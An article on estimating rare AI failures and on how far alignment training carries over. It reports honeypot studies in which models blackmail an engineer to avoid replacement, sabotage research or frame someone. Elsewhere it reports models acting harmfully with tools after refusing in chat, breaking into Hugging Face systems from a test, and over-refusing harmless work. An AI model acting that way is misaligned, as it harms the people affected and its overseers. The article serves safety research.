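Good–Turing also doesn't measure what the generator never writes. Böhme limits his claims to inputs that the fuzzer can produce, and Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, point out that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach. A more repetitive generator therefore appears to have more complete output. If it wrote only 50 kinds of scenario, in equal numbers, the estimated unseen share would be nearly zero after 1,000 prompts.

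A developer can partly correct for this by estimating what a new initial list would add. In the fan-out structure described earlier, every prompt derives from one such list, so a low estimate may show only that the list is nearly exhausted. The developer could instead generate several lists independently and treat each one as a single sample.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) adapts the estimate to samples that each contain many items. It counts the samples that contain at least one singleton, rather than the singletons themselves. If seven of ten lists include a type of situation found on no other list, a new list has about a 70% chance of adding a new type. The ordinary estimate would count every such type and could exceed 100%. On eight real programs, the adapted estimate's median error was one fifth of the ordinary estimate's.

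Both versions assume that the generator draws each sample in the same way. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies fuzzers that learn from their earlier discoveries and so become more likely to find a given error as testing continues. A developer who shows the generator its earlier prompts and asks for something different creates a similar problem.

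### Forecasting the worst queries

Tests that all pass can still provide information about failures, because some queries may be more likely than others to produce one. For each query, Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a response shows the failure being tested for. They then use these measurements to forecast how high p will be for the worst queries in a much larger set.

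The forecast has three steps:

1. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts that under fairly general conditions these points will lie close to a straight line.
3. Fit the line and extend it to rarer queries.

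In an invented example, a test of 1,000 queries gives a score of −2.0 at the top 1% and −1.5 at the top 0.1%, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.06% and 1.1%. The score rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in rarity, so extending the line gives a score of −0.5 for the worst query in 100,000. That corresponds to a probability of about 19%, although no query in the test exceeded a few per cent.

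Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from this line. They compared these forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so lets ordinary queries influence the forecast for extreme ones. The table converts their average errors into factors, where 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Meaning | Test queries | Error, straight line | Error, log-normal |
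|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 100–1,000 | 50 | 250 |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold | 1,000 | 6 | 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk | Chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one response | 1,000 | 20 | 320 |

These results concern requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000 queries for worst-query risk and up to 500,000 for aggregate risk. An average error of 50 is large, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been far off. The straight line was also less likely to be falsely reassuring, because it underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

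Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful text or keyword, which a model can compute without writing any responses. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Their estimates of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

The method was also tested on misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the model under test answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The estimates of behaviour frequency were off by an average factor of 11, compared with about 12,600 for the baseline. However, a model's choice between two listed answers may not predict what it would do as an agent with real access to a server.

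The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This held in the experiments because the same generator wrote both. The results therefore show that a small sample of a generator's output can be used to predict failures in a larger one. This is useful for deciding how many prompts to write, but it doesn't establish what will happen with real users.

A rare situation can also make the scores depart from the straight line. Suppose 1 in 100,000 queries involves an unattended agent, which fails 20% of the time, while every other query has an elicitation probability below one in a million. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no unattended agent. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary queries and could not be used to predict the jump to 20%.

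### Oversampling risky situations and reweighting

A tester who suspects unattended agents can include far more of them than a random sample would, then correct for this afterwards. The technique is called importance sampling. Each test result receives a weight:

weight = frequency in deployment ÷ frequency in the test set

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the number of tests.

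Suppose half of 1,000 tests involve unattended agents, which make up 1 in 100,000 conversations in deployment. The weight of each such test is 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, and the weight of every other test is about 2. If 100 of the 500 unattended agents fail and no other test does, the raw failure rate is 10%, but the weighted estimate is

(100 × 0.00002) ÷ 1,000 = 0.000002

or 1 failure in 500,000 conversations. A random sample would need about 1.5 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one such failure.

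If unattended agents make up 1 in 1,000 conversations, the true figure is 100 times higher. More tests would not reveal this error, because it comes from the weight rather than the test results. Such errors are especially likely for tail cases, because developers rarely know how often those cases occur.

If the judge wrongly flags one ordinary response, it distorts the estimate even more. That one error adds 2/1,000, or 0.2%, which is 1,000 times as much as all 100 real failures combined. Even without such an error, 500 clean results only put an upper bound of about 0.6% on the failure rate in ordinary conversations, so oversampling gives a precise estimate for the suspected situation but a rough one for everything else.

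Situations missing from the test set have no results to reweight, so they add nothing to the estimate.

### Rare responses to a single prompt

Weights are much easier to obtain for a model's responses than for its prompts, because the model assigns a probability to every response. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used these probabilities to estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to a given prompt. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If a response has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 under the original and 1 in 100 under the unsafe version, its weight is 1/10,000.

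The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It could estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. At that rate, 500 ordinary responses would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

Many prompts produced such rare failures. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most predictable response to each, and to 74% at least once when it gave 10,000 responses to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

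Small changes in wording also had large effects. Another model reworded each request 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rewording raised the probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A tester therefore can't reliably estimate a cell's failure rate from a single prompt, even by running it thousands of times.

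Angell and colleagues then accurately predicted the worst-case risk on unseen queries. However, they split the reworded requests at random, using 30% to make the predictions and 70% to check them. Almost every original request would have had rewordings in both groups, so the experiment tested new wordings but not new kinds of request. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and they tried it only on single-turn prompts and models that do not reason before answering.

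In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied even rarer events. They estimated the chance that a random input would make a very small model produce a particular token, when the true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that produce the token often found none and estimated the probability as zero.

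Their alternative divides a rare event into a series of more common ones, as a one-in-a-billion chance can be split into nine successive one-in-ten chances. The method starts with many examples of the model's internal activity, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats with a stricter threshold. Multiplying the shares that pass each threshold gives the estimate. Its accuracy depends on a statistical description of the model's normal activity, which is only approximate.

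The best method depended on which errors mattered more. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better than the strongest alternative on two of three models and nearly tied with it on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the alternative could do better because it tended to overestimate. Overestimating is usually the safer mistake for tail cases, but a developer who overestimates every risk will have trouble deciding which to address.

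### When the sample comes from a generator

All these methods assume that the sample comes from the distribution of interest, or that the tester knows how to correct for the difference. Littlewood and Strigini made this a condition of predicting reliability from tests, and noted that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, comes close to meeting this condition for ordinary chats, but synthetic prompts generally do not meet it.

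The size of the problem depends on how badly the generator underproduces some situations. Let r be the largest ratio, across all situations, between a situation's frequency in deployment and its frequency in the generator's output. If the model fails equally often on real and synthetic versions of each situation, then

failure rate in deployment ≤ r × failure rate on synthetic prompts

After 10,000 synthetic prompts without a failure, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate for such prompts. In the earlier calculations, the generator underproduced the hospital agent by a factor r of 32 or, in the worse case, 100,000. An r of 32 raises the bound for deployment to about 1%, while an r of 100,000 raises it above 100%, where it no longer limits the failure rate.

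To estimate r, a developer needs to know how often each situation occurs in real use, but a sample of real conversations may be too small to show this. If none of 10,000 real conversations includes an unattended hospital agent, then by the rule of three such agents could still appear in up to 1 in 3,300 conversations. If they failed a fifth of the time, they could cause up to 6 failures per 100,000 conversations.

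## Whether training carries over to situations it left out

Researchers measure how far training carries over by testing models in held-out situations, kinds of situation they deliberately keep out of training. The results vary widely. Training on a small set of chat conversations nearly eliminated blackmail by AI agents in tests, but models trained on more than a hundred million words of documents still broke rules that those documents explained.

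### The gap in Claude 4's training

A honeypot evaluation gives a model the opportunity and a motive to act badly. In one well-known example, a model managing a company's email learns from the messages that the company is about to replace it and that the engineer in charge is having an affair. Researchers record whether the model threatens to expose the affair. Claude 4, Anthropic's leading model family in 2025, sometimes chose blackmail. The vast majority of its alignment training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools.

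Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

1. Alignment training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. The behaviour had spread from other training, such as training to complete tasks.
3. Alignment training had a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned from its initial training text, which includes many stories about AI systems that turn on people.

They hold the third largely responsible. Better alignment data reduced the misbehaviour, and so did new documents about well-behaved AI, even with no change to later training. Misbehaviour also fell during reinforcement learning in a model that had received neither improvement, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning were the cause. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the prompt called the AI "Claude" than when it used another name. This suggests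 the model had learned good behaviour partly as a trait of one character.

The evidence counts more strongly against the first explanation than the second. The reinforcement learning in that experiment used only tasks that targeted harmlessness, so it could not reveal damage from training on coding or other work. A successful remedy doesn't establish the cause either, because better ethical training might counteract a bad habit from any source. Whatever causes the name's effect, training prompts should vary the assistant's name, because companies often rename the models they build into products.

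### Near-copies of the test

The obvious way to fill such a gap is to train on situations like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 model-written scenarios with the same structure as their honeypots, keeping only conversations in which the model behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

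They then improved the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt during generation, for example to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to people, and removing those instructions before training. The earlier responses had often ignored the opportunity to misbehave, while the new ones were more likely to discuss why misbehaving would be wrong. Training on the new responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

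| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with better reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| More near-copies with better reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The two smaller sets of near-copies differ mainly in their responses, so any measure of prompt coverage would score them almost the same. A developer can therefore fill a cell with thousands of prompts and still leave most of the misbehaviour in place.

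The ethical-advice conversations matched the largest set of near-copies with about one twenty-eighth of the data. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma, and the model has no tools and faces no threat to its existence. The quality of the responses again made the biggest difference. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrites each response to fit the constitution better. It rose only to 2% when they skipped rewriting the prompts, a change within the margin of error.

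Training on advice also improved behaviour beyond the test. On an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while training on near-copies did not bring this improvement. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training. Those models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

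Training on near-copies of the test scenarios also means the test can no longer measure carry-over. Once a model has trained on blackmail scenarios, a low blackmail rate no longer indicates how it will behave in situations nobody thought to include in training.

### From chat to agents in other models

Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar effects. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) had the open model Qwen3.6-27B write its own alignment training data from a document of principles and a short list of subjects and threats. The model wrote prompts in pairs, and the two prompts in each pair differed in one important fact, such as whether an agent had permission to act. The training consisted only of single-turn chats, but average misbehaviour in agentic tests of blackmail, leaking secrets and letting an employee die fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. Training on an existing set of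 1,900 carefully selected safety examples reduced it only to 27.2%.

The experiment also gives some idea of how many prompts each scenario needs. The pipeline started from 935 scenarios and made up to eight attempts to write a pair of prompts for each. With one attempt per scenario, misbehaviour fell to 9.8%, and with two it fell to 1.1%. Four and eight attempts gave 3.3% and 3.8%, so going beyond two attempts brought no further improvement. The researchers didn't vary the number of scenarios, which would have been a more direct test of whether wider coverage helps.

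Much of the improvement depended on the model reasoning before it acted. With reasoning switched off, the trained model misbehaved 38.4% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the original model. A developer who tests the model with reasoning on could overestimate how well the training carries over to a cheaper product that runs with reasoning off.

Lowet and Kurzeja tested whether training on ethics helps a model resist misuse. They first trained small add-ons for a model on examples of refused requests and successful attacks, but these add-ons generalised poorly to new attacks. They then trained add-ons on ethical advice and fictional stories that contained no harmful requests. On a 4-billion-parameter model, these raised the model's success rate in resisting multi-turn attacks by about 15 percentage points. The gain was about 30 points when the researchers subtracted the effects of training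 on similar material without ethical content. The resulting "constitutional adapters" also almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information in an agentic test.

Part of that protection came from the model becoming more cautious in general. The adapters increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and made the model worse at coding and using tools. Results for three other small models were somewhat weaker and less consistent. An agent that refuses more often may be safer in a blackmail test, but it could harm a hospital by stopping halfway through moving the hospital's records.

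Training seems to carry over well from one subject to another. Jagadeesh and colleagues added a small share of conversations about beneficial traits to a model's reinforcement learning. On 44 of 53 tests that differed from the training data, the model did better than one given the same amount of other training. Training only on health conversations improved results on deception and on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Training without any health or science conversations improved results on health. A missing subject may therefore matter less than a coverage table suggests, if the training includes the relevant trait in other subjects.

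### Refusing in words and acting with tools

Ordinary safety training carries over less reliably from chat to tool use. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, both as plain chat and with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe action when it had tools. The wording also differed, because the tool version of each request mentioned specific tools. Safety reminders in the system prompt reduced the rate in every model, but one still acted unsafely on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports the same kind of gap in every model it covers.

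Just listing tools in a prompt can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) kept each harmful request the same and changed the surrounding instructions. A system prompt that encouraged tool use but listed no tools had little effect. When the prompt listed tools but required an answer in words, refusal rates fell in all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points. When it required a tool call, refusal rates were 16 to 84 points lower than in plain chat. The researchers used a judge model to score chat replies but looked for harmful tool calls in the tool conditions, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

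This may help explain an odd result from Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues took chat-based training tasks in which users made harmful requests, left the users' messages unchanged, and added tool definitions and more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, yet the model's behaviour in the honeypots improved faster than with the plain tasks, by a small but significant amount. The researchers made both changes together, so the tools may not account for the whole difference. But if a list of tools is enough to weaken a refusal, training prompts should include such lists even when the right response is only text, and adding them takes little work.

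Chat-based training can also hide a problem. In a November 2025 study of misalignment arising from reward hacking, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model still misbehaved as an agent after safety training on chat prompts. A developer who tested that model only in chat would have missed these failures.

These results seem to conflict with the success of ethical advice, which is also chat. One possible explanation is that many refusals teach a model what to write when a user asks for something harmful, while advice teaches it to compare possible actions. That fits Anthropic's experiments, in which well-reasoned responses were important. Yet even the training in *SIGMA* helped much less with harmful requests than with blackmail and similar acts, which it reduced by 95%. On a test of harmful requests to agents, it cut the average harm score by about a third, from 22.6 to 14.8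 out of 100.

### Documents and stories about well-behaved AI

Developers can also try to change a model's default behaviour in situations its training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which improved behaviour further. The blackmail rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens, so this method needs far more text than training on the advice did.

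Training on documents seems to work best when combined with examples of the right behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on documents explaining a set of principles, then on single-turn conversations that followed those principles. Misbehaviour in agentic tests fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning but no documents reduced it to 48% and 14% respectively. The principles dealt directly with self-preservation, the main temptation in those tests, so the models had to apply a relevant principle in a new setting but did not have to work it out themselves.

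The same researchers compared two ways of preparing a model for cases that its rules don't mention. One version of the document explained the reasons for each rule, and another of the same length split the rules into many more specific ones. Both reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules, but explaining the reasons did more to stop a model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify harm. One model did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the added rules and 2% with the reasons. *SIGMA*, however, found little difference in overall results between explaining values and adding rules, so more detailed rules can be a reasonable substitute for explanation.

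In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested documents on their own by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. In one model, about 1% of the training text described AI systems acting well in high-stakes situations. On questions about scenarios the documents covered, that model chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 45% for an ordinary model. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rates were 6% and 40%. The difference persisted after both models went through the same chat training.

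That is impressive carry-over, but the held-out questions were fairly similar to the rest. Claude wrote both sets from texts about AI safety, and every question offered a choice between one aligned and one misaligned action. This makes the misaligned choice easier to recognise than in a long task where nobody lists the options. The safety examples in the chat training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic content and dangerous information, and after the chat training the model's choices on questions about deception and power were slightly worse.

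OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports results from a more capable model and more realistic tests. Korbak and colleagues trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same kind of documents, a second on documents about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through maths, coding and other problems. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order. On most chat tests, the first two scored about the same, and on agentic tests the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

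OpenAI left out all other alignment training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, where alignment training followed the documents. OpenAI's result does suggest that multiple-choice questions are a poor way to check whether a gap has closed for agents.

### Rules that training never demonstrates

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* describes a more controlled test of what happens when training explains a rule but never shows the model applying it. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns trading runs to crews. A charter with seven clauses sets out how it should choose. The experiment had three stages:

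1. The model trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, including examples of AI systems following it.
2. It received general training in following instructions.
3. It trained on 8,192 assignments that followed the charter. Five of the clauses affected these decisions, and the other two never did.

Each model had a control that read unrelated documents in the first stage but had the same later training. The models and their controls all learned to follow the five demonstrated clauses. On the two held-out clauses, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time after reading about the charter, compared with 19% for its control. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. The charter documents therefore closed about 42% of the gap between the control and perfect compliance in the first model, and 15% in the second. They closed less of the gap when the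 researchers replaced the documents' examples of the held-out clauses with general descriptions.

The result was even worse in a second experiment, where models read about an invented version of the Python programming language and then practised some of its rules. As they practised, they followed the other rules less often, so training on some rules can evidently make a model worse at following the rest.

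The researchers also tested which motive a model would learn when its training examples fitted two. Every assignment in these examples both satisfied the charter and minimised cost. Models that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time when the two motives later conflicted. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the assistant chose the cheaper crew against the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter when asked about it in chat.

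The reversal is less strange than the 2% figure makes it seem, because the other 98% of the examples gave the model no reason to prefer either motive. Only the 164 conflicting examples distinguished the two, and all of them favoured cost. A coverage table could list thousands of examples of "following the charter" without showing that none of them required any sacrifice. A count of alignment prompts should therefore list separately the cases where good behaviour makes the task slower, more expensive or less successful.

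The training method also mattered. In another model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model was then trained to imitate examples, but by only 8 points when it was then trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning. Some models that reasoned before choosing quoted the charter and still picked the cheapest crew.

A developer's training differs from this experiment in several ways. Many of the charter's rules are arbitrary, such as the rule that a crew that has completed three runs in a week can't take another, or the use of a crew's rank in a register as the last tie-breaker. Nobody could work out such rules from general principles. An agent might, however, infer that it should not switch off its own logs from much of what it has learned about honesty and oversight. The experiment also used single questions without system prompts, a shortened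 form of general training and, in most cases, one training run per condition. The researchers expect that leading AI companies have more effective methods.

These differences make the result less relevant to broad ethical principles, but it is still relevant to local procedures. For example, a hospital might require two signatures before anyone moves certain records. A model can't infer that rule from good character, so the hospital has to state the rule in the prompt. The developer also has to train the model to follow such instructions under pressure.

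### Where carry-over is likely to fail

Training seems to carry over well when a familiar ethical principle applies to a new subject. It can also carry over from chat to agents if the training responses explain the reasoning, although training on ordinary refusals often doesn't. It carries over less reliably for specific rules the model has only read about, and it can fail when even a few examples reward the opposite behaviour.

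The unattended hospital agent combines several of these conditions. The hospital setting alone is probably not a serious problem, but the lack of a user and the access to servers may be, unless the training included tools and unsupervised situations. Training on routine tasks could also have rewarded the agent for finishing on time, much as the conflicting examples rewarded choosing the cheapest crew.

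These experiments also barely address whether a model notices harm that isn't obvious. In the blackmail test, the harmful action is plainly wrong, and the model has to resist it. In the hospital, pausing a logging system may look like an ordinary technical step, and even a model with good values might not notice that it could hurt patients. For this reason, and because models often recognise honeypots as tests, we can't assume that the near-zero rates measured there apply to the hospital.

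How well general training carries over could decide whether a situation it left out still needs its own prompts. In the invented calculation at the start, an unsupervised hospital agent failed 20% of the time and contributed 0.200 to expected harm. If general training cut that failure rate by 95%, as it did for blackmail and similar acts in *SIGMA*, the agent's contribution would fall to about 0.010, less than that of ordinary medical questions. If it cut the rate by only a third, as it did for harmful requests to agents, the hospital agent would contribute about 0.13, still most of the expected harm.

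## How to audit an alignment training set for completeness

No audit can show that a training set covers every situation, because nobody has a list of them all. A developer can still write down the features of situations that seem to matter, check which combinations the prompts reach, and find out how the model behaves in the rest. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Declare the dimensions and the values of each one.
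2. Label every training prompt with its values.
3. Compute coverage, starting with pairs of values.
4. Weight each cell by the harm that failures there would cause.
5. Write prompts for the gaps with the most weight.
6. Retrain the model.
7. Test it on held-out cells as well as on the newly filled ones.
8. Revise the dimensions to account for any surprising failures, and repeat.

The first step matters most, because every later step depends on the list of dimensions.

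### Coverage-driven verification

Chip designers use a similar loop called coverage-driven verification. They list dimensions, have a program generate random scenarios, and run the design on them with automatic checks for errors. They then record which cells the scenarios reached and aim the next batch at the gaps and failures. Developers of automated vehicles use the same method with dimensions such as weather, road type and the behaviour of other road users.

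Yoav Hollander says in Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026) that he co-originated the method. In Foretellix's *Coverage-driven alignment*, he proposes applying it to alignment. Foretellix sells verification tools for automated driving, so Hollander has relevant experience and a commercial interest.

Hollander proposes that a developer cross two dimensions at a time and vary everything else at random. The developer would train the model on a few stories for each cell of the resulting grid, test every cell, and repair the general area around each failure instead of the single case. They would test every cell again after reinforcement learning on long tasks, because that training could undo the earlier work. His main example is an AI chief executive, whose job may reward withholding information and managing what other people believe.

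He gives a small table of results. The figures are illustrative, not measurements.

| Role | Temptation | Failures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chief executive | Profit | 0.5% | 23% |
| AI assistant | Self-preservation | 1.1% | 100% |
| AI researcher | Reputation | 5.2% | 95% |

Coverage here means the number of tests run in a cell divided by the number expected. The chief executive has the lowest failure rate but also the fewest tests. If the plan called for 1,000 tests per cell, only 230 were run for the chief executive, and about one failed. The true failure rate could then plausibly be as high as 2.4%, more than twice the assistant's measured rate.

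Nobody has tested the proposal on a language model, and Hollander describes it as "a methodology import argument, not a result". He also expects it to help less against a model that deliberately deceives its testers, since an average failure rate means little if an adversary can pick the worst case every time.

One reader of the proposal objected that a map of situations is largely superfluous if developers align a model by giving it a good character. The reader argued that chief executives don't become more ethical with experience, so more scenarios may not make a model more ethical either. Hollander replied that the map is meant to help developers find where the character training worked and where it failed. He added that a developer who relies on character needs the map more, because "be of good character" gives no explicit guidance on, for example, fixing prices with a competitor.

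His reply is convincing for testing but less so for training. Kutasov and colleagues nearly eliminated misbehaviour in their agentic tests by training on ethical advice that did not cover the tested situations. An empty training cell may therefore need no prompts, but a developer has to test it to find out.

### Choosing the dimensions

Sensible people can choose quite different dimensions. Hollander suggests temptation, role, severity, what the model knows, complicating factors and the principle at stake. The earlier six-dimensional example shares the first three but has oversight, tools and language instead of the rest. With Hollander's list, the unattended hospital agent could fall into the same cell as a supervised one unless somebody listed the missing reviewer as a complicating factor.

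A developer can start with its written principles, since alignment training is supposed to make the model follow them. A principle about respecting human oversight suggests a dimension for the level of oversight, and possible conflicts between principles suggest kinds of temptation. But the principles can't supply dimensions that their writers didn't foresee. Hollander calls it a "spec bug" when a specification fails to capture what people want, often because it doesn't mention the situation. Such gaps are obvious once found, but nobody can list them all in advance. Principles also tend to concern conduct, so a developer may need another source for practical circumstances such as the length of a task.

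Incident records describe situations in which a model's behaviour has already mattered. In July 2026, OpenAI published reports on two incidents, which Hollander discusses in Foretellix's *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*. One concerned the long-running model described earlier. In the other, models taking a test of hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second suggests a dimension that someone writing ethical dilemmas might easily omit: whether the model can reach real systems from a supposedly closed test.

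Incident records don't have to involve AI. Engineers who work on automated driving often scan public accident databases for ideas, and Hollander recommends antitrust cases and governance scandals as sources for an AI chief executive. For the hospital agent, a developer could read reports of patient record transfers that went wrong. However, incident records leave out accidents that haven't happened yet and harm that nobody noticed. An investigator may also have failed to record the feature that mattered.

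Real traffic contains ordinary combinations of features that a developer might not think of. It is a poor source of prompts about new abilities and private business uses, as the studies of replayed conversations showed. It can also lack information about the setting, such as whether anyone was supervising, because a log contains only the text that the model received.

Large sets of generated dilemmas can reveal conflicts that appear in none of these sources. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used such a set to look for faults in developers' written principles. They started from 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", which other researchers had found in Claude's conversations with real users. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three models write requests that forced a choice between the two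 values in each pair. For example, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. The model has to choose between doing the task as asked and serving the business well.

The researchers also created two slanted versions of each request, in which the user clearly favoured one of the values. After they removed refusals and incomplete results, more than 410,000 requests remained. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then responded. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and the researchers used that scale to score the real ones. They measured disagreement as

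disagreement = the larger of the two standard deviations of the models' scores, one for each value

In a subset of about 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000, and most models diverged substantially on over 70,000.

The next question was whether disagreement between models points to faults in the principles. Three judge models compared responses from five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. All five responses failed to comply on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests that strongly divided the OpenAI models. If five models respond differently and none complies, the rules may conflict. In one such case, refusing would break a rule to assume good intentions, but answering would provide information that might be dangerous.

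These percentages depend heavily on the judges, whose agreement was only moderate (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For the requests with the most disagreement, all five responses failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. The researchers found that most of the judges' disagreements came from different readings of the principles, not from carelessness. Those differences can show a developer which rules need clearer wording before anyone can label prompts by them.

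The method has several gaps as a source of dimensions. The study tried under 3% of the roughly 5.5 million possible pairs of its 3,307 values, although each value appeared in about 90 pairs on average. The requests came from users in chat, not from agents' work. Because the method relies on disagreement between models, it also misses mistakes that they all share. If every model would switch off the hospital's logging system, the case would look uncontroversial. Most seriously for tail cases, Zhang and colleagues report that their data underrepresent genuine biological and chemical risks because safety measures blocked many attempts to generate examples.

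A developer can combine the four sources, then test each candidate feature before adding it to the list, for example with pairs of prompts that differ only in that feature. The feature belongs on the list if it changes how often the model fails or what the model ought to do. With about 140 prompts in each version, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 2% and 10%. The prompts should include high-stakes settings, since a feature such as missing oversight may have no effect on a request for a recipe.

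The values chosen for each dimension need the same care as the dimensions themselves. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) asks developers to justify how they divide a continuous quantity into levels. AMLAS is a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine learning component is safe. If a developer divides task length into "under an hour" and "over an hour", for instance, a 90-minute task with a person nearby will count as covering an overnight task.

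### Labelling prompts and filling the gaps

A program can extract some labels, such as which tools a prompt lists, but others, such as severity, need judgement from a person or a model. The labeller should work from the final text, not the generator's instructions, because a later rewrite may have removed an important detail. Each dimension also needs a "not stated" value. Many prompts give no information about supervision, and a labeller who has to guess may make an empty cell look covered.

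Coverage of pairs is a reasonable first measure. A developer can add triples for dimensions that seem to interact, and use set-difference coverage to find combinations that appear in incident reports but not in the training set. Each cell's harm weight is its estimated frequency in deployment multiplied by the harm per failure. These estimates will be rough, so the developer should check whether a tenfold error would change the decision.

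Filling a gap can make a model worse if the new responses are wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, analyse this for a simple linear model, where

value of synthetic examples = information gained − cost of random errors − cost of systematic errors

The errors are in the labels, which in alignment training correspond to the responses the model learns to give. Suppose σ² is the random error in real labels, τ² is the extra random error in synthetic ones, and η² measures the systematic error along one direction in the data. If σ² is greater than τ² and 2η² is greater than σ² + τ², the best amount of synthetic information, relative to the real information in that direction, is

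μ* = (σ² − τ²) ÷ (2η² − σ² − τ²)

With σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.5, a systematic error of η² = 1 gives μ* = 1, so the developer should add as much synthetic information as there is real information. If η² is 2, μ* falls to 0.2. When the systematic error is small enough, adding more synthetic information always helps.

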